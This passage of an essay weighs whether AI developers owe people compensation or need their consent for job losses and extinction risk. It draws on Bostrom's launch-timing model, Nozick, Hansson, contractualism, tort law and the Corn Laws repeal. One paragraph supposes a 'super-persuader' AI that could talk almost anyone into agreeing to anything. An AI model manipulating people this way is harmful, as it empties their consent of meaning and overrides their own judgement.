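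Mukoyama grants that unemployed workers are unlikely to have the means to hedge against a cut in their benefits. Many people exposed to AI are in the same position. A translator can buy shares in AI companies and hope that they rise as her income falls, but only if she has savings. Even savings wouldn't help her hedge against extinction, because no financial claim could pay out afterward.

### Leaving distribution to taxes and transfers

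Another defence is that governments should choose the projects with the largest net gains and use taxes and benefits to distribute those gains. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser argued for this in a 1979 paper, *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made a similar case about legal rules in 1994. Suppose courts charge richer drivers more for the same accident, so that someone earning $100,000 pays $1,000 a year more on average than someone earning $50,000. This rule takes 2% of the extra $50,000 and discourages people from earning it about as much as a 2% tax would. The rule also makes rich drivers too careful and poor drivers not careful enough. A 2% tax redistributes the same amount without distorting how people drive.

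Suppose the AI developer in the hundred-person example could build a gentler version of the system. Each of the ten gainers would get $40,000 instead of $100,000, and the ninety exposed people would lose nothing. The net gain would be $400,000 instead of $460,000. On Hylland and Zeckhauser's view, the government should allow the original version and tax each gainer $54,000 to repay the exposed. Each gainer would then keep $46,000, which is $6,000 more than under the gentler version, and the exposed would be no worse off.

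If transfers are costly, this works only when at least 90 cents of each dollar reaches the recipient. Hendren's estimate for middle incomes was nearer 65 cents. Kaplow and Shavell could answer that a design which favours the poor also reduces the reward for becoming rich, so it discourages earning just as a tax does. This answer is strong when a project's gains and losses depend on income. But job losses from AI depend largely on occupation, and a catastrophe would reach people at every income, so choosing a gentler system to protect people from these harms need not discourage anyone from earning more.

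A more basic difficulty is that the argument compares a gentler project with the original project plus a tax, so it does not show that the original is better if the tax never comes. Suppose the legislature will pay each exposed person either $7,000 or nothing. Compared with the gentler version, the original then leaves each of them $1,000 better off or $6,000 worse off, so on average they do better with the original only if the chance of payment is above 6 in 7, or about 86%. A regulator that can't raise taxes should estimate that chance before relying on the payment. If the chance is low, the regulator has good reason to let distribution affect which system it approves.

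National taxes also don't repay people in other countries. Suppose the ten gainers and nine of the exposed live in one country, and the other 81 exposed people live elsewhere. The gainers' government could tax each gainer $5,400 and fully repay its nine exposed citizens. The 81 foreigners would still lose a total of $486,000, which is 90% of the total loss, and that government doesn't answer to them. Unless the two sides agree on a payment, only the choice of project can protect the foreigners, so whoever decides whether and how to build should count their losses.

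The problem is worse for a risk of death, even within one country, because a tax can redistribute money but not danger. Only safer design, later deployment or a decision not to build would reduce the danger. A government that approves the more dangerous system and plans to deal with distribution afterwards may find that it has no way to do so.

### Consent before the risk

In 1980 Posner argued that people who lose from efficient rules have often consented, because they received compensation before the loss. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and doesn't win has no complaint, since she accepted the odds. Similarly, if a factory leaves town and land values fall, the landowners may have bought cheaply because everyone knew the factory might leave.

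Some people have accepted AI's risks in this way. An engineer who takes a large salary and shares from an AI start-up has been paid for the risk that it will fail. But in a market, people get paid for a risk only when they know about it and can avoid it. Dangerous jobs pay more because workers could take safer ones. A translator who trained in 2005 got no extra pay for the risk that language models would replace her, because hardly anyone foresaw it. Nobody can move somewhere safe from human extinction, so no wage or house price compensates people for being exposed to that risk.

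Coleman, in a reply to Posner, pointed out that compensation and consent are different. If I damage your property and leave enough money to cover it, I have compensated you, but you didn't agree to the damage. A lottery player has consented because she chose to buy the ticket, whatever the odds. If someone instead took a dollar from her purse and left a ticket worth a dollar, she would have the same odds but would not have consented. So even if AI companies had paid everyone in advance, they would still have to show that people accepted the deal.

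In *Cost-Benefit Analysis Applied to Risks*, Leonard and Zeckhauser (1986) defend cost-benefit analysis by appeal to hypothetical consent. They argue that everyone would agree to the option with the largest net benefits if the gainers could compensate the losers. This argument has some force for everyday regulation, because a government can't ask every citizen about every food additive, and people might sensibly choose in advance to let officials weigh the benefits and costs.

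But the agreement they describe includes compensation. The ninety exposed people would accept the project for $6,000 each, not for nothing.

A defender can argue that the project needs no compensation by asking what a person would accept before she knew which of the hundred people she would be. She would have a 10% chance of gaining $100,000 and a 90% chance of losing $6,000, for an average gain of $4,600. However, she would be much more likely to have an income of $60,000 than of $1,000,000. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, the project without compensation is about as bad for her as a certain loss of 8% of her income. With compensation, it is about as good as a certain gain of half a percent. She would therefore accept the project only with compensation.

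Her answer also depends on what she knows and how much she dislikes risk. What people will pay for safety depends on these things too and, as Pratt and Zeckhauser point out in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, on how risk and wealth are distributed. Anyone who appeals to what people "would have agreed to" has to choose which facts to assume those people know.

Dworkin had objected to arguments of this kind in 1973, in an essay on John Rawls's theory of justice. A hypothetical contract, he wrote, is "no contract at all". Suppose on Monday I don't know my painting is valuable and would sell it to you for $100. On Tuesday I find out what it is worth. You can't make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because I would have agreed on Monday. Dworkin thought that imagining an agreement could at most draw attention to some other reason why a result is fair. If the reason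 is that the exposed would benefit from AI, a defender should show that they would.

People rely on hypothetical consent when they can't ask for actual consent, as when a surgeon treats an unconscious patient. But governments can ask the people exposed to AI risk, through votes, referendums and representative panels. The legal scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that when someone imposes a risk on people without their consent, the safety of those exposed deserves more weight than the ordinary economic interests of the person imposing it.

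### Bostrom's case that the exposed would gain

If AI makes the exposed better off on balance, there is no loss to repay. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery supports this kind of defence. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If all goes well, he supposes, new medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

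Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The threshold also falls if people care less about distant years. Under the 3% yearly discount rate that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* uses as its middle case, the 1,400 years shrink to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, which puts the limit at 44%.

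The choice is rarely now or never, since safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. But waiting has its own cost, because people keep dying. Let p₀ be the risk if the launch were today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. Without discounting, the best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

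or immediately if this is negative. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19%. Beyond that point, a further year of safety work saves less expected life than the year's ordinary deaths cost.

A fuller version uses the 3% discount rate and assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good and that each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. The table shows how long to wait and, in brackets, the risk remaining at launch.

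| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait (5%) | 4.4 months (3.9%) |
| 20% | 1.1 years (17.9%) | 2.3 years (4.1%) |
| 50% | 8.4 years (20.6%) | 3.6 years (4.2%) |
| 80% | 12.5 years (21.4%) | 4.2 years (4.2%) |

The waits are fairly short, but some of the remaining risks are very large. In the left-hand column, three of the four starting points lead to a launch with roughly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

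Bostrom also expects safety work to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study, and then to slow down again. In one scenario, superintelligence would normally be ten years away and the starting risk is 50%. A decision-maker who could control the pace of development would do best to skip the ten years and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. Hence Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly run pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

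This is a persuasive answer to people who treat the world without AI as safe. An eighty-year-old with a failing heart stands to gain from faster medical progress, and a compensation analysis that left this out would overstate her loss. But the large numbers depend on the 1,400 years and on everyone receiving them.

### Who would actually gain

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country, or people who take part in a successful launch, will get more than others. This omission is serious for a compensation argument. Suppose a person has only a 1% chance of receiving the new medicine and will live 40 more years without it. If the launch succeeds, she can expect to live about 54 more years instead of 1,400, and the largest risk that would leave her no worse off falls from 97% to 25%. If the medicine adds only 20 years and she has a 10%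 chance of getting it, the limit is just under 5%. If she has no chance of getting it, any risk leaves her worse off.

Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or old have less to lose and more to gain. He is right about what they could gain, but poor people may be the last to get expensive treatments, so the argument works only if someone makes sure they receive them. A binding promise of access to these treatments would be a form of actual compensation.

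Even with equal access, people would disagree about timing, as *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges. Its formula shows how large the disagreement can be. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year. One person expects to live 8 more years without AI, and another expects 60. The table gives each person's expected remaining years.

| Person's expected years without AI | Launch now | Wait 12.7 years |
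|---|---|---|
| 8 | 700 | 254 |
| 60 | 700 | 996 |

The younger and the older person would both rather launch now than never. Waiting would give the younger person almost 300 more expected years, but the older one would lose about 450. Their combined total is higher if the launch happens now, at 1,400 expected years rather than 1,250, but the older person can't give any of his extra years to the younger one. Compared with a later, safer launch, an immediate one leaves her worse off, even though she gains compared with a world that never builds AI.

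People also differ in how they value a very long life. Bostrom notes that few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining years and dying at once. He allows for this by giving later years less value, using a curvature of 0.26 from health economics, but 1,400 years are still worth far more than 40. He also considers and rejects the view that a life of about seventy years is already full. Part of his evidence is a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients over eighty would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

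That study shows that old people value ordinary life more than others suppose, but not that everyone wants to live for centuries. A reader who replied to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that many people, religious and not, find the prospect repellent. A compensating variation depends on a person's own preferences, so an analyst who uses the compensation test can't credit someone with a benefit she doesn't want, even if Bostrom thinks she is mistaken about her own good.

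Other replies concern outcomes the models leave out. One reader objected that AI could put powerless people permanently under the control of others, which might be worse than death. Several thought that longevity research might extend lives without superintelligence. If it cut ordinary death rates to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause in his tables would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a finished system with a 50% starting risk.

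Another problem is that average life expectancy doesn't show how years of life are distributed among people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In that case, a project certain to kill 97% of people would still raise average life expectancy if the remaining 3% lived for 1,400 years, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, but the people killed would hardly have been repaid. The defence is more plausible when everyone lives or dies together, though Broome's objection to judging fatal projects in advance still has some force.

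### People who don't yet exist

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work but says they could change the result. Extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives, so someone who gives those lives weight will accept less risk and a longer delay. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that risks of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks.

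The difference arises because delay is riskier for an individual than for humanity as a whole. An individual with 40 expected years left faces a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of delay, while humanity faces only the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. Suppose that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI, now 50%, falls by a tenth of its value each year. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait about 38 years, until the risk was below 1%, compared with 9.4 years for the individual.

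This doesn't mean living people should have to wait. Many care much more about their parents and children than about people who may live in a thousand years, and a delay of 38 years would deprive most of today's old people of any chance of benefiting. But even if the defence shows that living people gain on average, it doesn't show that AI development is justified overall, and the compensation test can't take account of people who will never exist.

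### Benefiting people and asking them

The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's decision. Jan Kulveit, replying to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, complained that the paper treats the operation as a social planner's decision, whatever the patient wants. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final choice, and that an analysis of the options can help her make it. He said one can study the consequences without settling who ought to decide. That is a fair defence of the paper as advice, but it also means that nobody can use the paper as a substitute for the patient's decision.

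The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and asks you, the passenger, whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills you and two members of your family. You would refuse. The example is unfair to Bostrom in one way, because superintelligence might offer far more than five minutes. A closer comparison would be a taxi taking a dying passenger to hospital, where some passengers might say yes. In both cases, though, the driver ought to ask, and good odds would not justify jumping without asking.

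Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life. This is a guess that a survey could test. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

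This condition is demanding, and no existing institution could easily hold such a vote. But a majority vote is more realistic than unanimity, and it gives people more say than an estimate of what they would have agreed to. A majority could give the project political authority, but those who voted against it would still bear a risk they had refused.

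## Whether payment is owed for exposure, and whether it is enough

People who vote against an AI project and lose may still ask the developer for money. The developer might owe them payment as a condition of going ahead, just as a driver may use the road only with insurance. Or the project might be right even without payment, and the developer might still owe them money afterward. A developer might also claim, more boldly, that payment permits it to do something that would otherwise be wrong, such as risking people's lives for profit. These claims need separate arguments, because owing someone money for an act is different from buying the right to do it.

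### Debts left by justified acts

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, describes a backpacker caught in a sudden blizzard that threatens his life. The backpacker breaks a window to get into a locked, empty cabin and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Nearly everyone would agree that he was right to do so, and that he owes the owner for the window, the food and the furniture.

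To explain this, Feinberg borrows a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Infringing a right means acting against it, and violating a right means infringing it wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it. Some philosophers would say that property rights contain an exception for emergencies, so the hiker infringes nothing. Feinberg answers that this view can't explain why the hiker owes compensation. An owner with no right against the hiker might deserve thanks or even charity, but not compensation.

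The Supreme Court of Minnesota reached a similar result in *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910). The steamship Reynolds had just finished unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm made it too dangerous to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through. The waves threw it against the dock all night, causing $500 of damage. The court agreed that the crew had shown good judgement, but it made the ship's owner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. It compared the owner to a starving man who may take food without guilt but should pay for it when he can.

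In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co., a ship stayed tied to a dock during a storm and damaged it. The ship was worth more than the damage, so keeping it there passes the potential compensation test. The court still made the ship's owner pay the dock's owners $500. Anyone who thinks the decision was right accepts that a project can be justified and produce a net gain while the gainers still owe the losers compensation.

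The court limited its ruling to deliberate acts. If the ropes had broken without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, its owner would have owed nothing. An AI developer that knows about a danger and goes ahead for the gains is more like the crew who kept replacing the ropes.

Two judges dissented because they thought that someone who builds a dock and contracts with shipowners to use it takes the risk of storm damage. This resembles the "hard-boiled" view Hicks described, that people should have allowed for such losses. But the dissenters' argument depends on the contract, since a dock owner can set his terms with storms in mind, and most people exposed to AI risk have no contract with a developer.

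The hiker and the crew were also responding to emergencies they hadn't caused, and they damaged only property. A developer creates the danger and may put lives at risk. These differences make it harder to show that the developer acted rightly, but they don't reduce what it owes. If the hiker has to pay for the window, a company that chose to run a risk for profit can hardly owe less for the harm it does.

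Feinberg gives one example, also from Thomson, in which someone dies. An attacker drives a tank at you with a child tied to the front, and you can save yourself only by blowing up the tank. Feinberg thinks self-defence presumably justifies this. You owe the attacker nothing, but you have a strong obligation to make amends somehow to the child's parents, although nothing you give them compensates the child.

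### Exposure without harm

If the dock had survived the storm undamaged, the shipowner would have paid nothing, even though his crew had put it at risk all night, because the court made him liable only for the injury done. It is less clear that a developer owes nothing if it runs a 1% risk of extinction and nothing happens, because it could never have paid afterwards if extinction had occurred.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) considers three policies a society could adopt towards a risky act. It could forbid the act, allow it if the person responsible compensates anyone actually harmed, or allow it if that person pays everyone exposed to the risk. Paying only those who are harmed is much cheaper to administer.

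For ordinary risks, people can convert payment for exposure into payment for harm, and the reverse. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of an injury that calls for $1 million in compensation. On average, one of them will be hurt. If everyone gets $100 for the exposure, they can pool the money to pay that person the full $1 million. If the law requires compensation only for victims, each person can sell a company the right to any future compensation in advance, for up to $100. Nozick notes that selling this right would let people benefit while alive from compensation for their own deaths.

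Neither arrangement works for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Compensation for that risk has to come in advance, or as something people will receive if they survive. Nozick suggests that if nothing can compensate for death, paying everyone exposed to the risk may be the next best policy.

It is harder to explain why a mere risk should create a debt. Nozick asks how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before the risk itself violates them. The traditional theory of natural rights sets no minimum harm, since stealing even a pin violates someone's rights, and he finds it difficult to see how such a theory could set a minimum probability without being arbitrary. But if every risk creates a debt, drivers owe money to everyone who lives near the roads they use.

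He suggests that a risk may cross a person's boundary, the limit her rights set on what others may do to her, because she knows about the risk and fears it. Someone who spends years worrying about an AI catastrophe has lost something even if the catastrophe never comes. But fear can't be the whole explanation, since a developer could then owe less by keeping people ignorant. A person who has never heard of the danger may still have a complaint that someone risked her life for his own benefit.

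### Why not allow anything that the gainers pay for

A supporter of compensation might propose that anyone may cross another person's boundary if he fully compensates her afterwards. Nozick defines full compensation as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than she would have been if the other person had not acted. In the hundred-person example, this rule would allow the AI project if each exposed person got $6,000.

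Nozick's first objection to the rule is that it would cause fear. Suppose you hear that a man broke his arm on someone's property and got $2,000 in damages. You might think he did well out of it. But if someone told you that he might break your arm next month, and would pay you $2,000 if he did, you would probably spend the month afraid. If a society allowed assaults as long as the victims were paid, many people would live in fear, and those who were never assaulted would get nothing for that fear. Nozick thinks this is why we forbid assault instead of just requiring attackers to pay compensation. Taking someone's car and paying for the inconvenience is different, because few people would be afraid of it.

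He admits that the fear is puzzling, since by assumption the victim would be no worse off overall. He answers that people fear particular parts of a package even when they would welcome the whole. People might respond the same way to an offer of AI-funded wealth with a small chance of extinction. An analyst who added up the gains and losses would then miss a real harm, unless they had asked people what compensation they would need for the fear as well as the danger.

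Nozick's other objection is about how the gains are divided. If you would pay up to $10 to do something to me and I would accept as little as $6, we both gain at any price in between. Full compensation sets the price at $6, so you get the whole $4 gain. Nozick calls this division "unfair and arbitrary". No one has shown that the buyer should always get the best possible price.

In the hundred-person example, exact compensation leaves each gainer $46,000 ahead and each exposed person no better off. Before the project started, the exposed could have held out for more. If the two groups had equally split the net gain of $460,000, each exposed person would have received about $8,560, and each gainer would have kept $23,000. Nozick calls the price they would have negotiated market compensation. He has no theory of what that price should be, and the argument doesn't depend on an even split being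 right. But a developer that acts first and repays exact losses later has denied people the chance to bargain.

Nozick is prepared to allow some acts without prior consent if the people responsible pay compensation. These are acts whose victims are impossible to identify, or for which an agreement would cost more than the act is worth. An AI developer could appeal to this exception, because negotiating with eight billion people would be too expensive. However, Nozick excludes acts that people fear even when they expect compensation, and a project that may kill everyone is probably one of these, at least for people who know about it. He also says that efficiency alone doesn't justify crossing people's boundaries, and admits he has no precise rule for when the benefits are large enough.

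Nozick is more definite about pollution. He would allow a polluting activity only if its beneficiaries would be willing to pay enough to cover the victims' losses. This is the potential compensation test, but Nozick adds that the beneficiaries "actually should compensate" the victims. An airport, for example, might soundproof nearby houses and make up any remaining loss in their value. Nozick treats this payment as part of the justification for the activity, unlike Kaldor, who left it to politics.

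He also considers whether a society owes anything to people it stops from taking risks. If it forbids someone with epilepsy from driving, it takes away something almost everyone else is allowed to do, so the people made safer should help pay for taxis or a chauffeur. But a factory's neighbours owe its owner nothing for refusing to accept an unusually dangerous process, because the owner has lost only the most profitable option. By this reasoning, a government wouldn't have to compensate a company for forbidding it to build a dangerous AI system. Patients whom the system might have cured would have a separate complaint.

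### Risks that people exchange

Most of us impose small risks on one another every day without paying compensation. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, tries to explain why this is acceptable while still not allowing the powerful to endanger anyone they choose. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and looks for a rule to determine when other considerations override it.

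The usual rule in risk analysis is that total benefit must exceed total risk. Hansson uses the example of a gas leak in a factory to show what this rule leaves out. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and expose 10,000 neighbours to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each. Sending the repairman means an expected 0.9 deaths instead of ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

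One alternative is to allow a risk only if the person exposed to it gains more from it than she loses. But this would ban most traffic, since other people's driving does little for her. Hansson therefore lets people exchange risks. For example, she and other drivers accept the danger from each other's cars. The exchange can also be indirect, as when she lives near a factory whose products she never buys while people elsewhere live near the factories that supply her. Hansson's test is whether the whole system of risks works to her advantage.

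Hansson thinks even this isn't enough. A society could have one class that does all the dangerous work and is barely better off than it would be outside society, while another class lives in comfort and safety. Everyone would benefit, but most of the benefit would go to people who take none of the risk. His final rule therefore allows a risk only if it belongs to a system of sharing risks that is fair and that also benefits the person who bears this one.

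If the $6,000 loss in the hundred-person example stood for the money value of a risk, the project without compensation would pass the usual rule but not Hansson's. If the exposed were paid exactly $6,000 each, they would break even, so the project still wouldn't work to their advantage. At $7,000 each, they would come out $1,000 ahead, while each gainer would make $37,000 and bear no risk. That may not be a fair share. Hansson doesn't define a fair share, and his rule can't settle a dispute over the right amount until someone does.

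Applying the rule does show what is unusual about AI. Drivers endanger one another on roughly equal terms, but a farmer in Bolivia imposes no comparable risk on an AI company in California. He therefore has to receive some of AI's benefits in exchange for the risk he bears. These needn't be cash, and cheap medicine might do as well. But the system doesn't work to his advantage merely because someone could send him benefits.

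### Judging a risk before or after the harm

Under contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. Each person objects only on her own behalf, and many small complaints don't add up to outweigh a large one. So a society may not kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk.

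Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of being severely injured by falling debris. Ex ante contractualists judge each person's complaint before anything falls. They allow the flights because that risk is a smaller burden than giving up air travel. Ex post contractualists consider the expected outcome, in which about ten people will probably be badly hurt. Each of them will have a stronger complaint than any passenger who had to stay at home. Ex post contractualism therefore seems to forbid flying and many other ordinary activities, a conclusion most people find absurd.

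Suppose that debris from a plane tears off the arm of Jeb, an Amish farmer. The philosopher Rahul Kumar, who takes the ex ante view, would allow flights only if airlines take proper care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. Endörfer agrees that Jeb should have such a claim, but argues that the ex ante view can't explain it. That view gives Jeb's injury one-millionth of its full weight. If $1 million would be the right payment for an arm, the view supports giving $1 to each person under the flight path, so Jeb would get no more than his uninjured neighbours. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

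The ten million people could pool their dollars, as Nozick suggested, and have enough to pay $1 million to each of ten victims. But the pool covers Jeb only if someone has set it up. An ex ante contractualist might do better to borrow from Feinberg and say that the airline infringed Jeb's right to his arm, however reasonable the flights were. That would explain why the airline owes Jeb compensation, but the contractualist would have to give up the idea that Jeb's claims depend only on the risk he faced beforehand.

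The philosopher Johann Frick has a good argument for the ex ante view, which Rüger (2018) sets out and then criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of being unharmed and otherwise fails. If life in full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine gives each child an expected value of 9.99. A doctor treating one child would choose it, and every child is in the same position. According to Rüger, Scanlon himself moved away from the ex post view and credited Frick's work.

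Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has locked 26 hostages in separate boxes. You must let him either kill the person in the one weak box or shoot at the other 25 boxes, whose occupants would survive with injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her, because her complaint is by far the largest. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let the person in the weak box die. As in Broome's case of the sealed box of patients' names, whether someone is saved depends on whether anyone can see who would die.

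The vaccine protects the same children who bear its risk, so it is easy to justify to each of them beforehand, whereas the people under the flight path get nothing in exchange for their risk. Many AI risks resemble the flight path, and for those the ex post view is a better guide to compensation. If AI systems used in hospitals will almost certainly injure some patients, the companies that profit should pay those patients for the whole injury rather than for the small chance of it.

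The ex post view gives weaker grounds for objecting to a risk of extinction. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it. When that isn't nearly certain, even an ex post contractualist may discount the harm by its probability. A 1% chance of killing everyone will probably harm nobody, so the objection to it is much weaker on this view, while flights that will injure ten people remain forbidden. This strange result suggests that neither version of contractualism is a reliable guide to dangers that strike everyone or no one.

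Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. Such a theory could support paying Jeb for his arm and paying his neighbours something for living under falling debris. It could also give people a complaint about an AI gamble that turned out well.

### Sharing the benefits or charging for the danger

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues for compensating people for exposure using the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If someone builds superintelligence, she will bear her share of the risk whether or not she agrees, so the paper argues that fairness requires giving her a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. It also proposes a wider Risk Compensation Principle, under which governments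 would consider arranging compensation for people whom others put at risk. This matters most when nobody could fully compensate them after the harm, perhaps because they would be dead or the person responsible couldn't pay.

The argument depends on giving some weight to fairness, so a person who cares only about total wealth could reject it. It also doesn't specify the amount owed. The paper uses "commensurate" portion in one place and "some share" in another, which could be very different sums. By Jones's formula, the girl would need a permanent rise in consumption of about 6.5% to compensate for a 1% risk of death, but her consumption would have to triple for a 10% risk.

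Bostrom and colleagues think that superintelligence could make generosity very cheap. If world output grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it could give everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. They argue that it would then matter more that the wealthy gave something than whether they gave 1% or 10%. This is a sensible argument about charity, but the size of a debt for exposure should depend on the risk each person bore, not on what the debtors can easily spare.

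In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to collect damages afterwards. A company that will never have to pay for a catastrophe has too little reason to prevent one. Weil therefore wants courts to charge companies for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a company can pay for, and the accident shows that the company was also running an uninsurable risk, the court would add punitive damages to cover that risk.

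If each release of a system carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $100 million per release. If one release in ten causes a minor accident of the kind Weil has in mind, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages after each such accident to make the company pay, on average, for the risk of disaster. Insurers who expected to pay these sums would have a strong reason to check the company's precautions.

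The $1 billion would usually go to the person who sued, although some US states take a share of punitive damages. The girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing. If the court divided the money among eight billion people instead, each would get about 12 cents, less than it would cost to deliver. Nozick noticed the same problem with a polluter who does 20 cents of damage to everyone in the United States. The total is large, but no single victim has a reason to sue. He thought lawyers might bring cases on behalf of the whole public.

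Weil's proposal can make the girl safer without paying her. A universal share of the benefits would give her money but would not reduce her risk, because a careless developer would owe her as much as a careful one. A government could use both, or make the developer's contribution rise with the measured risk. It would have to set the amounts carefully, since Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the harm they do to others, without rewarding them for the good, could leave them with worse incentives than doing neither.

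### What payment cannot do

The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Theories of Compensation* (1989), distinguishes compensation that replaces a person's means from compensation that changes their ends. If a fire destroys a carpenter's tools, money for new tools lets him go on with the same life. If he loses his hands, a large sum might let him enjoy travel or music instead. He might say he is as happy as before, but he can no longer do the work he cared about. Goodin thinks the second kind of compensation does much less to excuse causing the loss.

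The compensating variation can't reflect this difference, because it is only the amount of money that would leave a person as well off as before. If AI costs a translator $6,000 a year, the same amount lets her buy what she used to buy. If it ends her profession, $60,000 a year might restore her income but not the work she had spent her life learning. Money for a risk of death can pay for other pleasures while she is alive, but if she dies, it has replaced nothing, for the reason Broome gave.

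One can object that people often accept money for the loss of things it can't replace. Miners and soldiers take extra pay for dangerous work, and it would be patronising to tell them they are mistaken. But they agreed to the exchange. Someone who decides for them that a different life would be just as good overrides their judgement about which life they want.

Coleman pointed out that payment doesn't amount to consent. Someone who breaks into a cabin to hold a party wrongs the owner even if he leaves money for twice the cost of the damage, because he has no emergency and could have asked. A company likewise wrongs people if it sends them cheques and then exposes them to a danger they would have refused.

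Payment sometimes removes the wrong. If the only complaint against an airport is that its neighbours bear the burden of other people's flights, paying them in full resolves it. Whether payment does the same for an AI project depends on the complaint. It can resolve an objection to losing income so that others can get rich, but not the objection that nobody had the right to gamble with people's lives, unless those people accept the money in exchange for the risk.

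Even acceptance may become less reliable as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system so skilled at argument that it could get almost anyone to agree to almost anything. Consent obtained this way would be worth little. They suggest the law might recognise a person's agreement only if she had her own qualified AI adviser.

If everyone exposed must consent, however, a single person could stop the project. Hansson points out that under the same rule, you could forbid me to drive through your town and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. We could all block one another, creating "a society of stalemates". This is a convincing reason not to require everyone's actual consent to every risk. Refusing to build AI also leaves people exposed, without their consent, to diseases it might have cured.

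Consent can still matter when unanimity is impossible. The risks from driving and heating are small, most people impose them on one another, and a government can tighten the rules if they turn out to be too dangerous. A risk of extinction from AI comes from a few companies, and nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. Those differences are a reason to require more agreement than we do for driving, though not everyone's. Under Hansson's rule, a woman who would refuse any sum for a 1% risk of extinction could not veto the project. But the developer would have to show her that the risk was part of a fair system that worked to her advantage, and offering her exactly what an analyst thought her risk was worth would not be enough.

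## What happened to the losers in trade reform and nuclear testing

Governments have imposed losses and dangers on people before, and researchers have estimated some of what those people lost and received. The repeal of Britain's Corn Laws and American trade with China lowered some people's incomes, as AI may. Fallout from US nuclear tests put people at risk of death without their consent.

### Landowners and the Corn Laws

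Kaldor used the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws as his example of a reform whose gainers could compensate the losers. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev, 2020) estimates who gained and who lost from the repeal. Irwin and Chepeliev built a model of the British economy from a table of what each industry bought and sold in 1841, then simulated removing a 28% tariff on imported grain. They ran the simulation under two sets of assumptions about how strongly trade and land use respond to prices.

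| Effect of repeal | Weak response | Strong response |
|---|---|---|
| Return to land | −3.1% | −3.9% |
| Wages | +0.8% | +1.0% |
| Return to capital | +1.0% | +1.3% |
| Well-being of the richest 10% | −1.4% | −1.4% |
| Well-being of everyone else | +0.3% | +0.6% |
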